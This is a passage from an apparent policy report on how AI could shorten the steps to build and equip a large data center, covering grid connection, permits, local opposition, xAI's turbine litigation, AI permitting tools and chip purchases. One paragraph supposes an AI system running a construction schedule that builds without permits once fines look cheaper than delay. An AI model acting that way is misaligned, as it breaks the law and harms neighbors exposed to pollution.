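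Construction is usually the longest step. The utility may need a state certificate for a new line and rights of way from landowners. It also needs large transformers, which had an average wait of 128 weeks in mid-2025, according to the research firm Wood Mackenzie. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's densest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that new sites above 100 megawatts could wait up to seven years for a connection. Even with SPP's 90-day studies, a site in Oklahoma could still wait years for a substation.

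### Why utilities want collateral

Because a load request costs little, a developer can file requests in several places for a single data center and build wherever power is available first. The utility cannot easily tell which requests are serious. If it builds for all of them, its other customers may have to pay for lines that nobody uses, but waiting for certainty delays the real projects.

Many requests to connect to the grid appear to be speculative. By late 2025, developers had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of large loads to the main Texas grid, whose record peak demand is about 85 gigawatts. In PJM's region, a planned emergency purchase of generating capacity could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 after utilities lowered their large-load forecasts, according to Jefferies analysts cited in Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces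 utility risks* (2026). Forecasts can also rise sharply. The Chicago utility ComEd told PJM to expect 11 gigawatts of extra demand by 2040, 6 gigawatts more than it had reported a year earlier, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026).

Utilities respond with special tariffs, meaning published prices and conditions that regulators have approved. Ohio's utility commission approved one for AEP Ohio in July 2025. It applies to new data centers above 25 megawatts and has four main terms:

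- The customer pays for at least 85% of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less.
- The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including as many as four years in which demand builds up.
- The customer must show that it can meet its financial obligations.
- A customer that cancels its project or cannot meet its obligations pays an exit fee.

If the example site were in AEP Ohio's territory, the company would have to pay for at least 850 megawatts after the build-up period. If it used only 500 megawatts, because its chips arrived late or it had too few customers, it would still pay for 350 megawatts it didn't use. Dominion's equivalent terms in Virginia start in January 2027 and require a 14-year contract, with minimum charges based on 85% of contracted demand for power lines and 60% for generation.

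After the Ohio commission acted, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the dropped requests may have been genuine, from developers that found the terms too expensive or took their projects to another state. But a developer that expects to use the power loses little by promising to pay for it, so the terms should deter speculative requests more than serious ones.

A solvent party therefore has to back the service agreement. If the site belongs to an LLC with few other assets, the utility will normally ask for a guarantee from the parent company or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't. Suppose the new lines and substations cost $400 million and the LLC walks away after paying $60 million. The utility would have to recover the remaining $340 million from someone else, because the LLC wouldn't have the assets to pay it.

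For this step, access to capital matters more than finding a human proxy. A person can sign in name only, but the parent company or bank backing the contract has to risk its own money. An AI system with a willing signatory but no backer would not get a contract from AEP Ohio, whereas a system that ran purchasing for Microsoft would start with one of the strongest balance sheets in the world.

Connecting to the grid and buying electricity can involve separate contracts. In Ohio and most of Texas, a data center operator chooses its own electricity supplier. It may sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for the output of a particular plant at an agreed price. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island that Constellation planned to restart. The plant's owner can use such a contract to raise money, so its lenders care whether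 the buyer can keep paying for the full term. In most other states, the local utility has a monopoly and signs the contracts with power plants itself.

Regulators sometimes have to approve those contracts too. In November 2026, FERC authorized agreements under which a new affiliate of the Indiana utility NIPSCO will supply power for large loads, according to Troutman Energy Report. The structure is meant to protect NIPSCO's other customers from the costs. AI could compare thousands of possible supply deals and negotiate many of the terms, but an affiliate deal like this would still have to wait for the regulator's approval.

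### Federal changes since December 2025

FERC has spent the past year trying to speed up connections without making other customers pay for them. It began with data centers next to power plants (co-location). In December 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable, partly because it did not account for customers who can limit how much power they draw from the grid (FERC, 2025). It ordered PJM to offer three new services, which Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* describes as alternatives to ordinary transmission service.

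Interim service lets a site draw power when the grid has spare capacity, while the utility builds the upgrades. Under firm contract demand, a one-gigawatt site with 700 megawatts of its own generation could reserve just 300 megawatts from the grid. Non-firm contract demand also limits how much the site can draw, but the grid operator can interrupt the supply. In June 2026 FERC set some of the terms for these services and sent parts of PJM's proposal back for revision, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

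On June 18, 2026, FERC issued six orders on large loads in general, one to each regional grid operator under its authority. Each operator had to justify its existing rules or propose changes. FERC suggested treating a new customer as a large load if it needs at least 50 megawatts and connects above 69 kilovolts. According to Wilson and Li, the procedures FERC wants include studies that take 60 to 90 days, applications at any time of year, and financial commitments that increase as a project advances. FERC also wants operators to publish the cost of upgrades and use standard agreements to recover that cost if a project shrinks or fails.

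FERC emphasized that, under the orders, states still decide which power plants to permit and what retail customers pay. The local utility often requests transmission service on the data center's behalf. A faster federal study would therefore not settle a dispute in Ohio over who pays for a local line.

PJM proposed that large loads could connect without bringing matching new generation, but would then lose power first when supplies were short. On October 9, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers but rejected the rest. The plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. By contrast, Ireland's regulator decided in December 2025 to require new data centers to provide generation or storage that matches their demand.

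FERC extended the deadline for answering the June orders from August to mid-November. On November 16, PJM filed a 1,067-page plan to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) describes an early screening round, after which applicants would decide whether to put up money and show that they were ready to build. PJM would apply stricter requirements earlier than it does now, to remove speculative projects before they slow the others.

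Studying a new power plant and a data center together may avoid duplicate work and show where placing them near each other could reduce the need for long-distance lines. But some of the customers who are supposed to benefit are unconvinced. *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (Isabel Miller, 2026) quotes Reuters reporting that the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, told PJM's board in October that combining the processes could lead to longer delays. *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (John Miller, 2026) makes a similar case on behalf of a group of corporate energy buyers. Delays could plausibly arise if a power plant drops out and engineers have to redo the results for the data centers in the same study. Earlier deposits should make this less common but cannot prevent it.

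FERC has not ruled on the plan. PJM asked for a 60-day comment period and a decision within 120 days, which would be mid-March 2027. The other grid operators' filings focus on flexible demand, new capacity and cost transparency, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). The law firm Day Pitney reported in a summary for New England's power market that New York's operator was aiming to make a further filing around March 2027.

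The emergency purchase of capacity is also unsettled. On September 29, FERC accepted PJM's proposal but suspended it for five months and opened a hearing on how to divide the costs, when utilities may leave, and how much collateral electricity suppliers must post. If the company applied to PJM today, it would not know which study process would apply to it or how much of the region's new capacity it would pay for.

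### AI in interconnection studies

Grid operators have begun to use AI in the engineering work for grid connections. In April 2025, PJM announced a multi-year project with Google and Tapestry, a grid-software venture of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The partners planned to automate application checks and combine data from dozens of tools into one model of the grid. Their announcement included no measured time savings. SPP and Hitachi announced a similar project that year, aiming to cut the time for analyzing power-plant connections by 80%.

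MISO, the Midwestern grid operator, reported that software from Pearl Street Technologies took 10 days to reproduce the first phase of a study that had originally taken 686 days, with broadly similar results. The software automates power-grid simulations and searches for suitable upgrades, and does not depend on a language model. The comparison probably exaggerates the saving, because the original 686 days would have included gathering data and settling questions that the repeat run could skip. It still suggests that the calculations need only a small part of that time.

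AI might speed up the studies PJM requires before connecting a power plant without shortening the time set aside for decisions and negotiation. PJM's rules allow 120 days for the first study and 180 days for each of the next two. One recent second phase began on December 3, 2025, and was expected to finish on June 5, 2026, almost exactly the time allowed (FERC, 2026). Developers get 30 days after each of the three studies to decide whether to continue, and the parties then have 60 days to negotiate the final agreement. Even if AI reduced every study to a single day, these periods would still total 150 days.

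Developers use the waiting periods to consult their boards and lenders, and engineers cannot start the next study until they know which developers have stayed in. AI could help a developer decide in an afternoon, but the whole group still has to wait for the slowest developer unless FERC approves a shorter deadline. SPP's 90-day process shows that operators can shorten studies considerably by changing the rules.

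Staff at the utility and grid operator also have to accept the results. If a model misses an overload, they may face a blackout and penalties for breaking reliability standards. They will probably check AI-generated studies closely at first and less closely as they gain experience. This check does not depend on a law requiring a human, as Delaware has for company directors, so an operator could reduce it without waiting for legislation.

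### Generating power on site

A company can start sooner, without waiting for transmission lines, by running the first buildings on its own gas turbines, engines or fuel cells and later keeping these as backup. These on-site plants need an air permit. xAI used truck-mounted gas turbines this way to start its first Colossus site in Memphis in 2024.

On-site gas plants need turbines, which are in short supply. GE Vernova, one of three main makers of large gas turbines, told investors in December 2025 that it expected its orders and reservations to reach about 80 gigawatts by the end of that year. That is roughly four years of output at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in 2026. A company that ordered large turbines today could get its grid connection before they arrived.

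Smaller machines are often available sooner, and demand has brought in new suppliers. In 2025, Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, agreed to sell 29 turbines based on its engine, with a combined capacity of 1.21 gigawatts, to Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site. Small units usually burn more fuel for the same output and need more maintenance. A site with no grid connection also needs spare units. The example site would need twenty 50-megawatt units to meet its full demand and several more to cover breakdowns and repairs.

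On-site generation replaces the utility's agreement with other contracts. A turbine maker wants a deposit to reserve a place in its production schedule. A pipeline company, like an electric utility, risks building a connection for one customer who then doesn't use it. A gigawatt of gas generation also ties up a lot of capital. A solvent buyer can often reach these agreements faster than it can get through a grid study, because the sellers are private companies that want the business.

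The most practical arrangement may be to combine grid power with on-site generation. Under PJM's interim service, a co-located data center could take grid power when it is available and run its own plant at other times, without waiting for every grid upgrade. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* identifies faster access as a main benefit for developers. FERC's June orders would extend similar services to flexible data centers that are not next to a power plant. If the company also wants to sell surplus power, its plant needs its own connection study. PJM has a fast track for projects of at least 250 megawatts that can open within three years, but PJM will consider only ten requests a year, according to Howland's *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects* (2026).

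| Act | Who must perform it | AI's possible share | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load request | The company; the utility reports it to the grid operator | Nearly all of the preparation | Days or weeks to file; PJM updates its forecast yearly |
| Proof of site control and deposit | The company | Checking documents and arranging payment | Days or weeks once it has the land |
| Engineering studies | The utility and grid operator | Most of the calculation and data checking | About 2 years in PJM, with 1 year proposed; 90 days in SPP |
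| Cost allocation | The utility and grid operator, under FERC and state rules | Estimating costs and benefits | Little extra under settled rules; months if disputed |
| Service agreement | The company and utility, often with a parent or bank as guarantor | Drafting and much of the negotiation | 60 days allowed in PJM's power-plant process; longer in a dispute |
| Lines and substations | The utility and its contractors, with state approval where required | Design, scheduling and purchasing | Several years; Dominion warned of up to 7 |
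| On-site generation | The company, equipment makers and gas suppliers | Design and choice of equipment | Often years for large turbines; less for smaller units |

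## Construction and environmental permits

The company's one-gigawatt site needs a vote from local politicians, plan approval from building officials, and air and water permits from environmental agencies. Each permit can take time in four ways: preparing the documents, legally required waiting periods, the officials' review, and a vote with an uncertain outcome. AI can greatly shorten the preparation and, if agencies adopt it, the review, but it cannot shorten a 30-day comment period or make a county board approve the site.

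### The permits and who decides them

Land-use approval usually comes first. If the site is farmland where current zoning excludes data centers, the company asks the county to rezone it or to grant a special-use permit, which allows a use that the zoning accepts only case by case. The application includes a site plan and studies of traffic, noise and drainage. Consultants need months to prepare these. An AI system might need days, plus the time for people to take any field measurements. County planners then review the application and usually ask for changes. A planning commission holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation, then the elected board holds its own hearing and votes. State law requires public notice before these hearings, often two weeks or more. After the vote, opponents have a limited time to challenge the decision in court (30 days in Virginia).

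Approval of the Digital Gateway, a plan for about 2,100 acres of data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, took much longer than the notice periods required. The county began considering a change to its land-use plan in 2021 and adopted it in November 2022. The county board approved the rezonings in December 2023, after a meeting of about 27 hours, and residents sued. In August 2025 a judge declared the rezonings void because the county had not advertised the hearing properly, and the developers appealed. An AI system that checked the newspaper notices against the statute might have saved the approval, but it couldn't have shortened the meeting, because hundreds of residents had signed up to speak.

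Building permits leave officials less choice. The building official checks the plans against the building, electrical and fire codes and must issue the permit if the plans comply. Lawyers call such a decision ministerial rather than discretionary. There is normally no public hearing or vote, so nearly all the time goes into preparing drawings that an engineer can seal, the official's review, and rounds of corrections. On large projects, officials often issue separate permits for grading, foundations and buildings so that work can start before the last drawings are ready. AI could save a larger share of the time on building permits than on any other permit, although inspectors still have to visit as the buildings go up.

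The company also needs an air permit before it installs its backup generators. A state or local agency decides whether to grant it, and the type of permit depends on how much the generators could emit. For example, 400 diesel generators that each emit 40 pounds of nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog, per hour would together emit 8 tons an hour. The default in federal guidance is that an emergency generator could run for 500 hours a year, so the site could emit 4,000 tons a year. Where the air meets federal standards, a data center that could emit 250 tons a year needs the most demanding kind of construction permit, and the agency has up to a year to decide once the application is complete. If the company accepts a binding limit of 30 hours a year for each generator, the total falls to 240 tons and a simpler permit is enough.

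Software can find that limit in seconds, but the agency's engineers still have to check the emission rates. The public typically gets 30 days to comment on a draft permit that contains such a limit. The agency has to consider the objections and may hold a hearing. In Memphis, xAI applied for an air permit for 15 gas turbines in January 2025 and received it on July 2.

Agencies can issue permits faster when they want to. In November 2026, Texas regulators granted an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data-center campus 24 days ahead of schedule, according to *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCE) Wins Texas Air Permit 24 Days Early* (Scott, 2026). The approval came soon after the state lifted its pause on data-center permits and before the inauguration of a new governor who has promised a longer pause. The timing suggests the change of governor mattered at least as much as the quality of the application.

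Water permits vary more in how long they take to get. Any large construction site needs a stormwater permit, usually from the state, to keep mud and chemicals out of nearby streams. Most projects use a general permit with standard conditions. Under the federal version, the company files a notice, waits 14 days, and can start unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) objects. If the project fills wetlands, the company also needs approval from the Army Corps of Engineers. For small areas, typically up to half an acre, the company can often proceed if the Corps hasn't responded within 45 days of a complete notice. Larger areas need an individual permit, which requires public notice and a decision on whether the project serves the public interest. That process can take a year or more.

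A project that needs a Corps permit, uses federal land or receives federal money may also need federal environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires the agency to study the effects of its decision before making it, but not to choose the least harmful option. The agency writes an environmental assessment if the effects are minor and a much longer environmental impact statement if they are significant. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two years for a statement, which agencies can extend. Statements finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* project page lists other laws that shape the process, including the Endangered Species Act and the National Historic Preservation Act. Each can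 require the agency to consult another body with its own staff and deadlines.

A better application therefore speeds up some of these steps much more than others. Suppose a rezoning takes ten months: three to prepare the application, four for planners to review it and get corrections, and three for notices and hearings. If AI cuts the preparation to a week and a cleaner file cuts the review to one month, the whole process still takes more than four months. If the county's planners adopt AI too, the review might shrink to a few days, leaving little except the three months of notices and hearings, after which the board can still reject the rezoning.

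Local officials sometimes refuse large projects. In August 2025 the Tucson City Council voted unanimously against annexing the land for a data center called Project Blue, after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer redesigned the cooling to use less water and pursued the same site outside the city limits. AI could help with such a response by redesigning a project overnight or comparing hundreds of other sites, but the developer would then need approval from a different set of officials.

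### Local opposition and the votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

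Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua adopted outright bans (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The example site would use 40 times the 25-megawatt limit, so none of those towns could approve it without changing the law. All seven measures in Illinois also went against data centers. Some of the votes there and elsewhere had less legal force. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026), a tracker of the measures, includes advisory questions alongside bans, zoning referendums and votes on agreements with developers.

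*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters' main grievances were utility costs and pollution. A developer can address both, for example by paying for grid upgrades or choosing cleaner generators, and AI could help it design and explain such offers. People who distrust the developer or don't want the industry nearby at all are harder to persuade.

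These votes are not a random sample of American communities, because data centers usually reach the ballot where someone has already proposed one and opponents have organized. Thousands of other places held no vote. But opposition in Ohio extends well beyond the towns that voted. Trapnell also cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Developers can still look for willing counties, and large projects need only a few, but each refusal leaves fewer willing places with land, power and fiber-optic connections.

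Local opposition was already stopping projects before the election. Heatmap, a news organization that covers energy and climate, counted at least 25 data-center projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used about 4.7 gigawatts. Data Center Watch, a research project on local opposition, used a broader measure and found that opponents had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between late March and June 2025. That total includes projects that may still go ahead, so the count of cancellations better measures what communities have stopped. The 4.7 gigawatts probably still overstates the lost capacity, because some developers will have moved to other sites.

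Temporary bans, or moratoria, are harder to count because any of thousands of counties and towns can adopt one and many last a year or less. A moratorium typically gives officials time to write new rules before they accept applications. Developers face a fixed wait that preparation cannot shorten, and the new rules may be stricter.

### xAI's gas turbines

A company can also start without a permit and argue about it afterward. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, did this with gas turbines on both sides of the Tennessee-Mississippi border.

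xAI started up its first Colossus site, in Memphis, on gas turbines in 2024. The county health department, which issues air permits there, took the view that turbines in place for less than 364 days were exempt. By the spring of 2025, aerial photographs that an environmental law group commissioned appeared to show as many as 35. The permit that the county issued that July covered 15, so xAI had been running turbines for about a year by the time it received an air permit for any of them.

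xAI then built a larger power plant a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told the company that those turbines would not need permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. The civil rights organization NAACP sued in April 2026. Its complaint, as Stan (2026) describes it in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025. By April there were at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, and the NAACP estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The state eventually allowed 69 temporary turbines to run without a permit.

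The Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the government could end a case that private citizens had brought under the Clean Air Act. The judge refused on October 19, 2026, finding no plausible reading of the act that gave the government this power, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice is one of the groups representing the NAACP.

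On October 30 the same judge, Debra Brown, rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She accepted that the state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but held that the court did not have to follow that position. She wrote that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules Mississippi had adopted. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* reports this as a finding that the plant likely broke state air rules. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the court still has to decide whether xAI violated the Clean Air Act.

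The regulator responded that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. On November 9 and 10, the state's permit board heard a challenge to a separate permit for 41 permanent turbines at the Southaven plant. Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the board upheld the permit. xAI therefore has state permission for its permanent plant while the lawsuit over the temporary turbines continues.

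The company also began building without stormwater permits. Its subsidiary applied for them in 2026, but at a meeting in July state officials realized that construction had already affected about 30 acres. Inspectors visited the site of the planned $20 billion data center the next day and found that work appeared to have begun around the start of the year, although the property's last stormwater permit had expired in 2023. The state can fine the company $25,000 a day, and the company told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). That is about 0.03% of the data center's planned cost.

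The possible air penalties are larger. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, leaving a finished $30 billion site idle for lack of power costs them about $8 million a day. On these assumptions, even the maximum fine would cost less than waiting, and courts often impose much less than the maximum.

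Acting first has therefore made commercial sense for xAI so far. It is riskier where a court is likely to order a shutdown, or where lenders require every permit before releasing money. xAI also had a regulator's assurance about the turbines, which most developers would not get. A wrong guess also harms the neighbors, who breathe the exhaust while the case goes on.

The case matters for automation because a permit delays a project only if the developer waits for it. An AI system in charge of a construction schedule could compare the fine with the cost of delay as easily as a manager could. It would then build or wait depending on whether the company had told it to treat a missing permit as an expense or as a reason to stop.

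### AI in environmental review

Government agencies are testing AI for their own part of the permitting process. The most developed federal effort is PermitAI, which the Department of Energy has funded at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory since 2023. Its tools for NEPA reviews search more than 140,000 past review documents, sort public comments, and draft sections of new reviews. More than 700 people have tested the search tools.

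Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI* slides report time savings that vary widely by task, from at most about 15% on drafting to about 50% on research and 94% on processing comments. The comment tool handled more than 2,500 comments an hour in trials with the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and two other agencies. The laboratory says the tool classified comments much as experts would, but that does not show how often it misclassifies a serious objection. Such mistakes matter because an agency that overlooks a substantive comment may have to defend the omission in court.

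The drafting figure looks low for a task that language models do quickly. It comes from work with OpenAI on a test that Acharya, Lakha and colleagues describe in *DraftNEPABench*. Nineteen experts prepared 102 tasks from published impact statements. In each task, an AI agent had to write one section, such as the effects on groundwater, from a set of technical documents. The agents, which were coding tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic running 2025 models, averaged 8 to 14 minutes per draft.

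Experts then graded drafts for 25 of the tasks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means mostly correct with minor omissions. Anthropic's agent averaged 4.1, Google's 3.4 and OpenAI's 3.2. These grades somewhat overstate the usual quality of the agents' drafts, because each agent wrote five drafts per task and the experts saw only the one that AI judges had rated highest. The drafts were clear but less accurate, and experts found vague facts, data in the wrong place and faulty citations.

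Those errors help explain the modest saving. The experts estimated that an agent could save one to five hours per subsection. If five hours is 15% of the work, a subsection takes about 33 hours, and an expert still has to spend most of that time on analysis and checking. The models tested are now more than a year old. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, so reviewers could check less closely and the saving could grow far beyond 15%.

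A federal official still makes the decision. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes the tools as support that needs oversight from federal staff, who remain responsible for the result. It also mentions data center siting as a use. PermitAI would help with the example site only if a wetlands permit or some other federal action triggered a review, and it would shorten only the agency's own work.

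### Plan checking and automatic approval

City and county governments are trying similar tools on building plans. After the wildfires of January 2025, Los Angeles and the surrounding county adopted software from the company Archistar that checks designs for rebuilt homes against local codes. Homeowners can find errors before they apply, which should mean fewer rounds of corrections. At the launch, the project's backers predicted that a process of weeks or months could take hours or days. Building officials still review the plans and issue the permits.

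SolarAPP+ goes further and approves some permits without an official reviewing them. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed this software for solar panels and batteries on homes. An installer enters the details of the system, and the software checks them against the electrical and building codes and immediately approves a design that complies. Either SolarAPP+ or the city's own permit software then issues the permit, depending on how the city has set it up. An inspector later visits the house with a checklist that SolarAPP+ produced.

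Cook, Akar and colleagues (2024), in *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)*, compared these permits with ordinary ones in places that used both.

| Measure, for solar panels without batteries | Ordinary permit | SolarAPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for review | 7 business days | 0 |
| Median time from application to passed inspection | 47.5 business days | 33 business days |
| Projects that failed at least one inspection | 29% | 35% |

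Automatic approval eliminated the review but cut the total time by only about 30%, because installers still had to fit the panels and arrange an inspection. SolarAPP+ may not account for all of that saving, which is twice as long as the median review. Installers who choose the software may also be more efficient to begin with, and Cook and colleagues did not control for such differences.

The higher failure rate comes mostly from Phoenix. Excluding it, the rates were 23% for SolarAPP+ and 26% for ordinary permits. Where inspectors recorded a reason, 78% of failures among SolarAPP+ projects involved poor installation work, which no review of the plans would have caught. These results give little sign that removing the human reviewer made the installations worse, as long as an inspector still looked at them. The cities also saved about 9,000 to 22,000 hours of staff time in 2023.

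Local governments were slow to adopt the software, even though it is free to them and works instantly. Among the 97 that had fully adopted it by the end of 2023, the median time from first contact to a trial was 505 days. More than 70 of them joined in the last months of that year, largely because California had begun to require automatic permitting. By the end of 2024, 215 had fully adopted it, according to NLR, as the laboratory is now called. The Sierra Club reported more than 520 partner jurisdictions in 17 states by December 2025. Most states still do little to encourage adoption. In a report on solar permitting, 24 states received a D and 22 an F, according to pv magazine USA's *New report finds adoption of solar permitting best practices eludes even the best states* (2026).

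SolarAPP+ works because governments had already decided that any rooftop system that meets the code may go ahead. Approving an application requires no judgment, so removing the official changes little except the speed. A county could treat data centers the same way by zoning an area for them, setting limits on noise, height and water use in advance, and letting software approve any plan that complied. Developers often reuse a building design at several sites, which would make the checks easier.

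Some places used to come close to automatic approval. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, long allowed them in certain districts without a vote by its elected board. In March 2025 the board ended that arrangement, and it now decides on new data centers case by case. The board wanted more control over what got built, even though the software needed for automatic approval was improving at the time.

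| Act | Who must perform it | AI's possible share | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special-use permit | The elected council or board votes, usually after advice from a planning commission | Nearly all of the application and much of the planners' review | Months to years; more than 2 years for the Digital Gateway, before the lawsuit |
| Building permits | The building official, on plans that an engineer has sealed | Most of the drawing and code checking | Weeks to months |
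| Air permit | The state or local air agency | Emission estimates, drafting and sorting of comments | About 6 months for xAI in Memphis; up to 1 year from a complete application for a major source |
| Stormwater permit | The state agency or EPA | Nearly all of the preparation | 14 days after filing under EPA's general permit |
| Wetlands permit, where needed | The Army Corps of Engineers | Mapping, design changes and drafting | Often 45 days for small areas; a year or more for large ones |
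| Federal environmental review, where triggered | The federal agency whose decision triggers it | Research, drafting and sorting of comments | Deadlines of 1 year for an assessment and 2 years for an impact statement, which agencies can extend |

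## Buying chips and obtaining export licenses

Chips and other computing hardware account for about two thirds of the example site's $30 billion cost. An AI system could plan this purchase and place the order under the rules on electronic agents, but the supplier chooses its customers and wants to know who will pay. If the chips stay in the United States, the company usually needs only a supplier willing to sell. Sending them abroad can require an export license, which the US government may refuse even if the application is well prepared.

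### How a large chip order works

The company would probably buy complete servers from a manufacturer such as Dell, which gets the GPUs from Nvidia. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia decides how many chips each customer receives. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and saw no point in giving them to a customer whose data center wasn't ready. A late permit or grid connection could therefore also delay the company's chips. Being able to pay doesn't guarantee an allocation either. Later that year, Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, said he and Elon Musk had taken Huang to dinner and begged him for GPUs.

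The buyer and supplier then agree on the price, payment terms and a delivery schedule. For example, the data-center company IREN announced two linked contracts in November 2025. Microsoft agreed to rent computing power from IREN for five years for about $9.7 billion, with 20% paid in advance. IREN agreed to buy Nvidia GB300 chips and related equipment from Dell for about $5.8 billion. It planned to install them in stages through 2026 in Texas, in buildings with about 200 megawatts of power for computers.

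Microsoft's advance payment of roughly $1.9 billion covered a third of Dell's bill, and IREN had to pay the rest with its own cash and loans. Microsoft could end the contract if IREN missed its delivery dates, so IREN could lose its customer if Dell shipped late. At the same price per megawatt, the example site's 770 megawatts of computing would need about $22 billion of equipment.

Chip suppliers sometimes help their customers pay. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, over several years. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares for one cent each, in batches that depend on OpenAI's purchases and AMD's share price. AMD was betting on OpenAI in particular, and few other buyers could have obtained such terms.

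Deals of this size normally go to the board's human directors for approval. Delaware law lets directors act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically, so a board that already understood the deal could approve it in an afternoon. Before then, an AI system could write the board's briefing, model the effects of late deliveries, and negotiate most of the contract.

### What changes with the size of the order

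Software already buys many things with little human involvement. In a trial that Harvard Business Review described in 2022, Walmart used a chatbot to negotiate with 89 suppliers of equipment and services for its stores. The chatbot reached agreements with 64% of them, in 11 days on average. A program can also rent GPUs from a cloud company by the hour. One Nvidia B300 cost $7.19 an hour in November 2026, according to a price index cited by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, eight would cost about $58 an hour. The cloud company has little reason to ask who approved the purchase, because it charges an account and can cut off a customer who stops paying.

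A multibillion-dollar order exposes the supplier to much larger losses. Nvidia has to reserve manufacturing capacity long before it delivers, and in late 2025 it reported about $50 billion of commitments to its suppliers. If a large buyer defaults, Nvidia may have to resell the chips after a newer model has reduced their value. It will therefore check the buyer's assets and who guarantees the debt, as a utility would.

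Export law gives suppliers another reason to choose customers carefully. A company may not sell goods when it knows the buyer will use them in breach of the rules, and "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen. A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking how the goods will be used. Fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, and willful violators can go to prison for up to 20 years. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei.

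The supplier also has to find out who owns the buyer. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes US guidance from May 2026 confirming that advanced chips need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. AI could do much of the work of tracing ownership, since following a chain of companies through public registers is slow for people and easy to automate. AI would help less when the registers are wrong or when someone has to visit a building and count the servers.

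US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, of passing Nvidia chips to China, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia had said in 2025 that its checks on Megaspeed found no diverted chips. Huang resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive but was back in charge by December 4, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The suspicions remain unproven, so the case doesn't establish that Nvidia's checks failed. But a supplier that checks its own customers loses a sale whenever it finds a problem, and better software would not remove that conflict of interest.

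### Applying for an export license

The example site's chips would ordinarily need no export license, because the company is American and the chips stay in the United States. If the company also wanted to send chips to a data center overseas, it would apply for any license it needed to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles applications under the Export Administration Regulations.

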